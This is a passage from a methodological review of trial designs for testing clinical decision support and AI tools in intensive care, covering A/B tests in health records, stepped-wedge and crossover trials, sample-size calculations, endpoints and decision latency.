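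Patients who are on the unit when it switches conditions are exposed to both. Longer blocks reduce their number but leave fewer blocks to compare. Dropping these patients from the analysis is risky, because those who stay longest are often the sickest. Researchers can instead count each patient under the condition in force on admission, but this dilutes the difference between conditions.

### A/B tests inside the health record

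NYU Langone began randomising its own alerts, letters and phone calls in January 2018 and completed ten such projects in a year. The team cost less than $350,000 a year and used only outcomes that the hospital already recorded. Alerts were an obvious target because the number in the record system had grown from 13 to 117 in five years (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021, *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*).

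The record system, made by Epic, had a built-in function that randomly assigned each patient to a group, and the alert's programming selected the version for that group. It had no such function for clinicians. To randomise nurses, the team would have had to make a list by hand and update it whenever the hospital hired someone. The team randomly assigned outpatient practices to groups by hand, then programmed the system to show each practice its assigned version.

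The first test was of an alert that prompted nurses on hospital wards to order a flu vaccine. They accepted it only 2% of the time. Many wrongly believed that they needed a doctor's signature, so the team wrote a version saying that no signature was needed. In a five-week trial, the system showed the old wording for some patients and the new wording for others. The alert fired 23.6 times per patient per day with the old wording and 23.1 times with the new (p = 0.52).

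Horwitz and colleagues call the decision to randomise patients a mistake, because virtually every nurse had seen both versions. After reading the new wording once, a nurse knew that no signature was needed for any later patient, whichever version appeared. The trial therefore can't show that the new wording was useless.

The larger improvement came without randomisation. The team found that the alert fired so often because, after nurses dismissed it, it came back the next time they filed the patient's observations. The next version had no dismiss button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not doing so. Alerts fell to 8.4 per patient per day, and then to 7.3 after the team excluded areas such as the recovery room and let nurses postpone the alert. Austrian and colleagues did not randomise these changes because they no longer thought the versions were equally good. A before-and-after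 comparison is usually weak evidence, but a change of season is unlikely to explain a two-thirds fall in alerts.

Vaccination did not rise with the new versions. Compliance at discharge was 90.8% during the randomised test, 87.7% with the dismiss button gone and 89.0% after the final changes. The benefit was fewer interruptions. Nurses who clicked "accept" just to clear the new alert also placed an order automatically. That may be tolerable for a flu vaccine, but the same design in a sepsis tool could lead impatient staff to order fluid unintentionally.

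The team randomised whole practices for its next alert, which prompted outpatient clinicians to help patients stop smoking. Some practices saw a message about the payment for counselling, some about evidence, and some about the institution's priorities. The team ran three rounds of four or five weeks each over eight months, adding and removing images in the later rounds.

Early reports favoured the payment message. Horwitz and colleagues called it the most effective and estimated that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more prescriptions a year. Austrian and colleagues also wrote in an early abstract that it was 5–10% more effective than the others. The published analysis, however, found no significant difference between the messages in how often clinicians accepted the alert. These were the rates in the first round:

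| Message in round one | Acceptance before the trial | Acceptance in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 26% | 27% |
| Evidence | 21% | 21% |
| Institution's priorities | 21% | 25% |

The practices that saw the payment message had accepted the alert more often before the trial began. Once the team accounted for differences between practices, the odds ratio for the payment message against the institutional one was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.67. The interval is very wide even though the round had nearly 27,000 alerts, because adding alerts from the same practices does little to separate the effect of a message from the habits of the practices that received it.

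The team had not checked acceptance rates before assigning the practices. It also randomised by practice although the system reported data by department, and the two did not always match. A reorganisation of the outpatient network during the trial added to these problems. Austrian and colleagues recommend checking baseline rates first and randomising at the level at which the system reports its data. An intensive care team could easily face a similar mismatch if the record system defines a unit by its beds and the rota defines it by its staff.

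Rapid tests suit questions about how to deliver a tool that a hospital has already decided to use. A team could test two wordings of a sepsis alert, whether to send it immediately or hold it for the next round, or whether to send it to the nurse or the doctor. The record system logs the response within minutes, and a poor version does limited harm if staff still monitor patients as usual. These tests still need enough events. The flu trial generated 91,168 alerts from 1,028 hospital stays because the alert repeated so often, whereas a sepsis alert that fired once per stay would have produced about a thousand.

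Short trials are poorly suited to testing whether a tool saves lives, because a change of wording will rarely alter survival enough to detect in a few weeks of admissions. Follow-up is less of an obstacle, since many outcomes in intensive care arrive quickly. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a paper on what medicine can learn from technology companies, lists length of stay and admission to intensive care among outcomes that short trials can collect. Horwitz and colleagues also restrict their programme to increasing the use of accepted practice, and say that projects testing whether a treatment is safe or effective should run as clinical trials. A model that recommends vasopressor doses clearly belongs in a clinical trial.

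### What the comparison arm receives

If the comparison arm has no tool, researchers can estimate the effect of installing one, but they have no live record of when it would have alerted. Running the tool in silent mode provides that record, but the tool then generates warnings that the clinicians treating the patient cannot see. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that this complicates both consent and the requirement for genuine uncertainty about which arm is better.

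NAVOY Sepsis, an algorithm made by AlgoDx, predicts sepsis in intensive care patients from four hours of vital signs, blood gases and other laboratory results. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (2024) randomised 304 patients at a hospital in Malmö, Sweden. The algorithm ran on everyone, but staff received its alerts for only one arm. AlgoDx's registry entry, *Early Prediction of Sepsis (ExPRESS)*, labels the arm without alerts a "sham comparator". A sham is normally an imitation that people can't tell from the real thing, which here would have meant sending staff meaningless alerts.

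The trial's primary aim was to measure predictive accuracy, as Sjövall and Persson (2022) stated in a conference abstract, although the design looks like a test of whether alerts help patients. Live alerts can distort that measurement. If staff respond to a correct warning by treating an infection early, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. Keeping the alerts silent avoids this.

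Three hours before the onset of sepsis, the NAVOY algorithm identified 80% of cases (sensitivity 0.80) and correctly classified 78% of non-cases (specificity 0.78). Running it silently on every patient could have produced the same kind of figures without randomisation. They are evidence about prediction and do not show that NAVOY improves care.

An existing score is often a fairer comparison than no tool. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four South Korean hospitals of DeepCARS, a deep-learning system that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. In the comparison periods, staff use their existing early-warning scores, since withholding monitoring would be unethical. The team set the DeepCARS threshold at each hospital to produce about as many alerts as the existing system.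 Otherwise any benefit might come from more frequent alerts rather than better prediction. The researchers finished recruiting in March 2026 and expect results in 2027.

When staff already depend on a tool, it makes sense to compare two versions of it. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* is a protocol for testing interaction warnings adapted to intensive care. The researchers considered it unethical to take warnings away from doctors who were used to them. Such a trial can show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no alert.

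### Parallel, crossover and stepped-wedge designs

In a parallel cluster trial, each unit stays in one arm throughout. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* is a protocol for a trial of this kind, planned for January 2026 to December 2027, that tests software for detecting misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. The researchers planned to group intensive care units by ventilator use, which affects the risk of a collapsed lung, and then randomise the units within each group. Both arms cover the same months, but differences between units remain in the comparison and can be large when there are few units.

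A cluster crossover trial largely removes those differences. Each unit spends one period with the tool and another without it, in random order. According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, the design can recover most of the statistical power that a parallel trial loses by randomising groups instead of individuals. If half the units start with the tool and half without, both conditions also cover the same months.

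The difficulty with crossover trials is carry-over, as it is in vignette studies. *Effect of Automated Telephone Infectious Disease Consultations to Nonacademic Hospitals*, a crossover trial in 21 German hospitals, tested expert telephone advice on treating a bloodstream infection. The researchers decided against randomising individual patients because doctors would probably have applied the advice to patients in the control group too. They left a one-month gap when a hospital switched from receiving advice to the control condition. Most current patients leave within a month, but doctors may remember good advice for years. A crossover is therefore most convincing for a tool whose value comes from new information about each patient.

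In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time, after which it keeps the tool. With three units and four periods, the plan looks like this:

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | silent | **active** | **active** | **active** |
| Unit B | silent | silent | **active** | **active** |
| Unit C | silent | silent | silent | **active** |

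Hospitals like this arrangement because it resembles an ordinary rollout. Trainers can prepare one unit at a time, and every unit eventually gets the intervention. Large trials of this kind are possible. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, a Swedish trial of measures to reduce unnecessary care, randomised 37 intensive care units to ten switching dates, though one unit later withdrew.

The promise that every unit will get the tool is a weak reason to choose a stepped wedge design. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that if the main purpose is to measure an effect, researchers can justify delaying the tool on some units only if they are unsure whether it works. In that case it may also do harm, and every unit will have been exposed to it by the end of the trial. The paper describes the design as more defensible where a phased rollout would happen anyway.

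### Separating the tool from the calendar

In the table, most of the active periods come late and most of the silent ones come early, so anything else that changes over those eight months can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Suppose the alert does nothing, every unit has the same number of patients, and mortality falls everywhere from 30% in the first period to 28%, 26% and 24% in the next three. Mortality then averages 28.7% in the silent cells and 25.3% in the active cells, so the alert appears to prevent more than three deaths per hundred patients.

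Comparing units within the same period removes the error. In months 3–4, unit A has the alert but units B and C do not, and all three have a mortality of 28%. *Five questions* calls these comparisons "vertical" and notes that they preserve the randomisation. The "horizontal" comparison of each unit with its own past is an ordinary before-and-after study. The first and last periods allow no vertical comparison, because every unit is in the same condition.

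Analysts usually combine both kinds of information in one model. In a simple version,

log(risk of death) = unit's level + period's level + alert effect × (1 if active, 0 if silent)

The unit's level accounts for lasting differences between units, and the period's level accounts for changes that affect all units equally. The exponential of the alert effect is the relative risk, so a relative risk of 0.9 means the risk is 10% lower with the alert on.

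Adjusting for time in a stepped wedge trial works only if the statistical model is roughly right. The model assumes that time affects every unit the same way, which fails if a new consultant changes practice on one unit alone. It also assumes that the alert has its full effect from the day it goes live, but staff may need months to learn to use it or may gradually start to ignore it. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that a stepped wedge is therefore at greater risk of bias than a parallel cluster trial, especially with a few dissimilar clusters. The DeepCARS trial has only four hospitals. Its researchers chose hospitals of similar size, include time in the model and plan a statistical correction for the small number of hospitals.

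If a hospital can switch an alert off without much carry-over, a crossover seems a better choice than a stepped wedge, because its design balances calendar time between the trial arms. If staff will learn from the tool and enough similar units are available, a parallel trial is safer.

### Two large stepped-wedge trials

The two trials below are useful for their design, but neither tested a modern AI tool.

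*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts in 17 intensive care units at ten American hospitals. The patients had a serious chronic illness and had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. One prompt asked clinicians to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other asked whether they had offered treatment focused on comfort and, if not, why. The forecasts came from the clinicians, not from software.

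The University of Pennsylvania's registry entry, *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions With Electronic Records in the ICU Trial*, describes a trial that grouped its hospitals into five pairs. Each hospital provided at least five months of usual care, then used one of two prompts, chosen at random, for twelve months, and then used both. This gave four arms: usual care, each prompt alone, and the two together. The combination always came last, so it was the arm most exposed to changes over time. The trial ran from February 2018 to October 2020, and its final months fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

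Clinicians completed the prompts for 75% of patients. Across 3,500 hospital stays, no version changed the primary outcome, length of stay, with deaths counted as very long stays. The prompt about comfort-focused treatment did lead to earlier comfort-care orders, after 3.6 days compared with 4.5, and more patients in that arm entered hospice care. The other 20 secondary outcomes did not change, so this is only modest evidence that the prompt affected care.

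A later trial from the same research centre, *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026), used prompts and default orders in 12 intensive care units to encourage the recommended smaller ventilator breaths. The estimated share of time patients spent on these settings ranged from 47.1% to 57.8% across the arms, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The changes varied from unit to unit, which makes an average effect harder to detect.

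*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports SCREEN, a trial on 45 general wards in five Saudi hospitals. The trial tested an alert based on qSOFA, a score that counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The alert fired when a patient had at least two within twelve hours. It ran silently on all wards for two months, then five more wards were due to switch to visible alerts every two months. Wards with visible alerts also received training, and their managers could see on a dashboard how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, so the trial compared this whole package with silent alerts.

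Because the software ran on both active and silent wards, the researchers could compare the patients who triggered alerts on each. Staff gave intravenous fluids within twelve hours to 14.4% of these patients on active wards and 6.8% on silent ones. The two groups may still have differed in other ways, since about 14.6% of all patients triggered an alert on active wards and 17.6% on silent ones.

Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment, the relative risk with visible alerts was 0.85 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.93), so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and patients under visible alerts were admitted later on average. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those under silent alerts. But the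 pandemic didn't affect all wards equally. Some became COVID-19 wards, and others became intensive care units and left the analysis for that period.

The analysis plan, *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021), adjusted for the hospital and for whether a ward was designated for COVID-19. It treated wards and periods as random effects, which pulls their estimated levels towards an average. This can leave part of a trend over time in the estimate of the alert's effect. The error could go in either direction, because more patients had COVID-19 later on but doctors were also getting better at treating it.

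The other outcomes were mixed. After adjustment, patients under the visible alert were less likely to need vasopressors, but more likely to have an emergency call for cardiac arrest, to start dialysis and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. The fall in mortality may be real, but the trial is weak evidence for a 15% reduction because the crude death rates were almost identical and a pandemic began halfway through.

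## How many clinicians, patients and units are enough?

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a statistically significant difference between the arms if the tool has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. With 80% power, one in five trials of a tool that has an effect of that size will miss it. Researchers also usually accept a 5% risk of finding a significant difference when the tool has no effect. A two-sided test can detect harm as well as benefit.

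### Randomising patients individually

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the standard formula for the number of patients is

n per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected death rates in the two arms. The 7.85 comes from 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, and it rises to about 10.5 for 90% power. The part in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary between patients.

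Suppose a team hopes that a tool will lower intensive care mortality from 20% to 18%. The part in brackets is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.3076, and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the trial needs about 6,000 patients per arm. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average public unit in Australia and New Zealand admitted 148 eligible patients every two months. At that rate, a single unit would take more than 13 years to recruit the 12,000 patients needed for both arms.

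The size of the expected effect matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. A team that expected mortality to fall from 20% to 10% would recruit only about 200 patients per arm. If mortality actually fell by two percentage points, the trial would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it.

Intensive care researchers have often overestimated the effect their trials would find. Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien (2010), in *Delta inflation*, examined 38 trials from five leading journals that had mortality as their main outcome. On average, researchers had planned for a 10.1 percentage point reduction in mortality and observed a reduction of 1.4. Only five trials gave any justification for the planned figure. Aberegg and colleagues suspect that many teams start from the number of patients they can afford to enrol and work back to the effect they would need.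 *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* reports a similar problem in cardiology, where 82% of the trials it examined had overestimated the effect.

Researchers have not agreed on the smallest worthwhile reduction in deaths. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes the team behind PEPTIC, a large intensive care trial of two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid, acknowledging this. The team ran the largest trial it considered feasible and calculated that it could detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 12.6%. Decision support affects survival only by changing what staff do, so even a reduction of two percentage points is ambitious for most tools.

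### Randomising whole units

The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, which is not true of patients on the same unit. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike these outcomes are, as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between units. It is 0 when units do not differ and 1 when all patients on a unit have the same outcome.

If average mortality is 20%, an ICC of 0.01 means that the units' underlying death rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of units lie between 16% and 24%. Even this small ICC represents a lot of variation for a trial designed to detect a difference of two percentage points.

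When researchers randomise units, they multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per unit. With 500 patients per unit and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. The trial now needs about 36,000 patients per arm, from 72 units per arm, or roughly 145 altogether.

Recruiting for longer on each unit does little to reduce that number:

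| Patients per unit | Design effect | Patients per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 12,000 | 120 |
| 250 | 3.49 | 21,100 | 84 |
| 500 | 5.99 | 36,200 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 66,300 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 20.99 | 126,700 | 63 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 patients per unit adds 30,000 patients per arm and reduces the number of units needed by six. More patients give a better estimate of each unit's death rate, but only more units can average out the differences between units, such as a rate of 16% in one and 24% in another. With an ICC of 0.01, a unit never contributes more information than 100 independent patients would, however many it admits, so this trial needs at least about 60 units per arm.

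Real units also differ in size, which further reduces power. A common approximation multiplies m by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of unit size divided by its average. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues found a CV of 0.76 across all admissions. With that figure, the example needs about 107 units per arm instead of 72.

### What ICCs do intensive care units have?

Two studies estimated ICCs from the same register of Australian and New Zealand intensive care patients. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) used data from 34 large specialist units, and Hughes-Gooding and colleagues used data from 132 public units of all kinds.

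| Outcome | ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.010 | Arnup and colleagues |
| Death in hospital, all admissions | 0.011 | Hughes-Gooding and colleagues |
| Death in hospital, ventilated patients | 0.021 | Hughes-Gooding and colleagues |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.038 | Arnup and colleagues |

The ICC of 0.01 in the example is therefore at the low end of the realistic range for deaths. An ICC of 0.022, the highest that Hughes-Gooding and colleagues report, would double the number of units needed. Length of stay has a higher ICC than death, perhaps because it depends partly on a unit's discharge habits and free beds. Local habits could influence a tool's effect on staff behaviour even more strongly, so a team planning a trial of antibiotic timing should not use an ICC for deaths.

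Trial reports give little help in choosing an ICC. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues cite a review in which only 12 of 59 cluster trials in critical care reported one. The median was 0.047, more than four times the figure in the example. Because a small error in the ICC can greatly change the required trial size, researchers should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

The trial's design can change the numbers just as much. Arnup and colleagues calculated the number of patients needed to detect a fall in intensive care deaths from 8.7% to 7.2%, assuming 1,200 patients per unit per year. An individually randomised trial would need 10,090 patients. A parallel cluster trial would need 134,792 patients on 113 units, but the two countries have only 37 units of that type. A cluster crossover trial would need 51,581 patients on 22 units over two years.

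How much the crossover design reduces the number of units needed depends on how stable units are over time, which researchers express as the correlation between patients admitted to the same unit in different periods. Arnup and colleagues estimated this correlation at 0.007. If it were 0.006, the trial would need 27 units instead of 22.

Stepped-wedge trials need many units and patients to be feasible. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues calculate that 50 units and 24,750 emergency patients on ventilators would give about 80% power to detect a fall of 2.7 percentage points over 22 months. They think such trials need outcomes that hospitals already record, because collecting extra data on that many patients would be impractical.

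### When there are only a few units

Most standard tests assume a large sample, which in a cluster trial means a large number of units. With only a few units, researchers have a poor estimate of how much units vary, and standard tests will produce too many false positives.

A simple correction is to compare the units' averages with a t-test, which has a higher threshold for significance when there are few units. In an ordinary large-sample test, a difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors. The t-test threshold is 2.31 with five units per arm and 4.30 with two. Planners also have to allow for this when they choose the number of units. Arnup and colleagues' formula for a parallel trial adds one unit per arm, which is a small increase for a trial with 72 units but a large one for a trial with four.

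### Clinicians and cases in a vignette study

Decisions in a vignette study are also correlated, both within clinicians and within cases. Each clinician answers several cases, so a good diagnostician contributes several good answers, and each case goes to many clinicians, so a hard case produces many bad ones. Statisticians call clinicians and cases crossed effects because neither is nested inside the other the way patients are nested inside units.

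Suppose 25 clinicians answer six cases with a tool and another 25 answer the same six without it. This gives 300 answers, but from only 50 clinicians and six cases. If the correlation between one clinician's answers is 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.5, and the 300 answers carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. Analysing them as 300 independent answers makes the confidence intervals too narrow and, if the tool has no effect, raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to about 11%.

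In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases. In planning the sample size, the team allowed for correlation between one physician's scores, which they assumed to be 0.05 to 0.15. They calculated that 200 to 250 completed cases would give more than 80% power to detect a difference of eight points out of 100, and the physicians completed 244.

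The team analysed the scores with a mixed model, which has this general form:

score = average + tool effect × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + clinician + case + remainder

The "clinician" term is how far a clinician tends to score above or below average, and the "case" term is how easy or hard a case is. The model treats both as random draws from a larger population and estimates how much each varies. It then calculates the uncertainty in the tool's effect from the number of clinicians and cases as well as the number of answers. When a decision is either right or wrong, researchers use a version that predicts the odds of a right answer.

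This model assumes that the tool helps equally on every case, which is often untrue because its advice may be excellent for one patient and wrong for the next. Researchers can add a term that lets the tool's effect vary between cases, but they then need many more cases. Suppose the tool adds five points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points between cases. With six cases, the standard error of the average benefit is at least 10 ÷ √6, or 4.1 points, even if thousands of clinicians take part. The study would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the benefit. With 24 cases, the standard error could fall to about two points.

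Sivaraman's sepsis experiment had 228 physicians but only six cases. Doubling the number of physicians would have given a more precise answer about those six patients but hardly any more information about sepsis in general. When clinicians' time is the main constraint, a team usually learns more by drawing each clinician's cases from a large pool than by giving everyone the same few.

Some teams leave cases out of their sample size calculations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* calculated a sample size of 28 physicians by assuming one question each, but every physician answered five. The extra answers were useful, but the calculation did not allow for differences between the cases.

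### Choosing one primary endpoint

Testing more endpoints raises the chance of a false positive. If a tool has no effect on speed, errors or workload, and the three results are independent, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten endpoints it is 40%. The trial of prompts in 17 American intensive care units, described earlier, had more than 20 secondary outcomes, so about one significant result per comparison would be unsurprising even if the prompts had no effect.

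The usual solution is to name one primary endpoint in advance and base the main conclusion on it. In his teaching notes on the University of York website, Martin Bland writes, "Choose one and stick to it." If the primary endpoint shows no effect, the trial is negative, and a significant secondary result is a hypothesis to test in another trial.

Researchers who can't choose have other options:

- They can divide the 5% between the endpoints. With three endpoints, each must reach 1.7%, which takes about a third more patients to keep 80% power for each.
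- They can rank the endpoints and test the second only if the first is significant. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% without extra patients, but a disappointing first result ends the testing.
- They can require success on every endpoint. That needs no correction for false positives, but two independent endpoints with 80% power each give only a 64% chance of success on both.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a trial of a warning system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients will deteriorate. The trial planned to randomise 86 hospital units, including intensive care, and named two primary outcomes, death in hospital and length of stay. The protocol sets a 5% significance threshold for each outcome but doesn't describe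 any correction for testing two. Its power calculation gives no ICC, so readers can't tell whether the stated 80% power allows for differences between units.

The primary endpoint also determines what else a trial can detect. A trial that randomises patients individually needs about 350 per arm to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who get antibiotics within an hour. It would need about 17 times as many to detect the two-point fall in mortality.

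### Looking at the results early

Results from a rapid A/B test inside the health record can arrive daily, but stopping as soon as one version is significantly ahead raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If researchers test a useless change at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a difference about 14% of the time. With ten tests, they will do so 19% of the time. Extending a trial by two weeks because the p-value is 0.07 also raises the false-positive rate. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because they are more likely to stop when random variation makes the tool look better than it is.

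Researchers can plan in advance when they will analyse the data and set a stricter significance threshold for each analysis. With five analyses, a threshold of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Alternatively, they can make the early thresholds extremely strict and keep the last one close to 5%, so that only a very strong early result stops the trial.

Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, argue for more flexibility because a hospital running such a trial mainly has to decide whether to keep the change, and because most of the cost comes before the first patient is included, so extending the trial is cheap. They favour Bayesian monitoring, in which researchers state beforehand how likely different effects seem, update those probabilities as data arrive, and stop when one version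 is probably better by enough to matter. Their example, a trial of suggested orders for patients with chronic lung disease, stopped early after its monitoring board reviewed such an analysis.

That flexibility is more appropriate for choosing between two wordings of an alert than for claiming that a sepsis model saves lives. Bayesian methods don't remove the problem of repeatedly looking at the data either, and teams that plan to use them should first simulate the trial to see how often they would adopt a useless tool.

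### Why a null result is not evidence of safety

Suppose the team testing antibiotic timing recruits its 350 patients per arm, and 20% die in each. This would not show that the tool has no effect on mortality. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about six percentage points fewer deaths to six points more, so the data are compatible with 60 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The interval would be wider if the team had randomised units. If some staff never used the tool, the trial could also understate any harm the tool does when it is used.

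To make a case for safety, researchers have to decide how much harm they must rule out and recruit enough patients to do so. This is called a non-inferiority trial, and Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, treat its sample size separately from that of a trial designed to show benefit. With 20% mortality in both arms, ruling out an increase of two percentage points takes about 6,300 patients per arm, and ruling out an increase of one point takes about 25,000. Few trials of decision support could recruit that many, so in most of them researchers can report only how large a harm their data exclude.

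In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it, with an interval from four points lower to eight points higher. That is compatible with both no benefit and the eight-point gain the trial was designed to find. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares this result with a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points. That gain lies inside the first trial's interval, but the tasks differed, so the second trial doesn't show that the first missed a real effect.

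Null results are even weaker evidence when the question is whether some groups of users benefit more than others. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the benefit of AI help did not differ significantly between more and less senior physicians (p = 0.10). The researchers warn against concluding that both groups benefited equally, because the study included only 42 physicians. Detecting a difference in benefit between two equal groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall benefit of the same size.

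Rare harms are the hardest to exclude. If none of 300 patients treated with a tool suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That would mean nine injured patients a year on a unit with 900 annual admissions.

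## When does a faster decision count as a benefit?

Decision latency is the time from a defined starting event to a defined clinical decision or action, such as from a drop in blood pressure to the first dose of an antibiotic. Researchers often choose it as an endpoint because hospital records already include many of these times, and because a trial needs far fewer patients to detect a change in treatment times than a change in deaths. But a patient benefits from a faster decision only if the treatment also arrives sooner and is the right one.

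### The steps from deterioration to treatment

Suppose a patient starts to deteriorate at one in the morning. The table shows two invented timelines for that patient, one with an alert running silently and one with the same alert displayed.

| Event | Alert silent | Alert displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient starts to deteriorate | 01:00 | 01:00 |
| Risk score crosses the threshold | 02:00 | 02:00 |
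| Nurse notices the problem | 03:00 | 02:10 |
| Doctor decides to give antibiotics | 03:20 | 02:50 |
| Doctor enters the order | 03:25 | 02:55 |
| Nurse gives the first dose | 04:15 | 04:15 |

When the alert is displayed, the nurse notices 50 minutes earlier and the doctor orders the drug 30 minutes earlier. But the pharmacy's next delivery is at four o'clock, so the patient gets the drug at the same time either way. Latency from the threshold to the order falls from 85 minutes to 55, while latency from the threshold to the first dose is 135 minutes in both arms.

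*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial in which staff received a page when a patient was at risk of missing the three-hour deadline for a standard set of sepsis treatments. Staff ordered the full set for 29.6% of patients in the paging arm and 21.1% in the comparison arm, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. The gain in delivery was smaller, at 5.6 points, with 22.7% of patients receiving the full set in the paging arm and 17.1% in the comparison arm.

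Before a trial, it is worth finding out which step takes longest. In the children's emergency room described in *Poor Compliance with Sepsis Guidelines in a Tertiary Care Children's Hospital*, the median time from triage (the first assessment on arrival) to antibiotics was 135 minutes. Staff typically took 7 minutes to obtain the drug and 17 to prepare and give it. Most of the delay came before the order, so an alert that helped doctors recognise sepsis could have saved a lot of time. The same alert would save very little time on a unit where doctors order promptly but the pharmacy is slow.

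Developers often report lead time, which is how much earlier than clinicians a model would have raised the alarm. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, reviewed 11 studies of emergency department models and found that many of the models warned two to four hours before clinicians recognised sepsis. *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* reports a median lead of 6.2 hours on old records and an estimated fall in mortality from 29.7% to 19.6% with early alerts. The estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alerts.

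Health records usually log when an alert appeared, when a doctor entered an order and when a nurse gave the drug. They rarely show when anyone read the alert or reached a decision. Some hospitals have staff record the missing times by hand. In *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, nurses had to record when they received an alarm, when they finished assessing the patient and when they told a physician. These times can show where a response stalls, but they have no equivalent in a trial arm where staff never see the alert.

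### Where to start the clock

Timing has to start from the same event in both arms. Suppose researchers measured from the displayed alert in the intervention arm, but from the moment the nurse noticed the problem in the control arm, where no alert was displayed. In the example above, the time to the order would be 55 minutes with the alert and 25 minutes without it. The alert would appear to delay the order by 30 minutes, even though the doctor placed it 30 minutes sooner with the alert.

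The usual solution is to run the tool in silent mode in the comparison arm and measure time in both arms from when the score first crosses its threshold. A trial at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals did this with a rule-based sepsis alert, according to the registry record on Syfrah (2023). The researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to an alert for the nurse, for the prescribing clinician, for both or for neither. When an alert was hidden from staff, the system still recorded its time. The primary outcome was whether the patient received a set of blood tests and antibiotics within three hours of the first alert, hidden or displayed.

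Starting the clock when a clinician first suspects sepsis can hide a benefit, because the tool may change when that happens. If an alert brings both suspicion and treatment forward by an hour, the interval between them stays the same. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments that measured time this way. Within an hour of suspecting sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid to 39.0% of children with the alerts and 38.9% without. That result alone would not rule out earlier treatment. However, the trial also found no improvement in time to antibiotics or in the number of children who developed shock, so the alerts probably did little, though the confidence intervals were wide.

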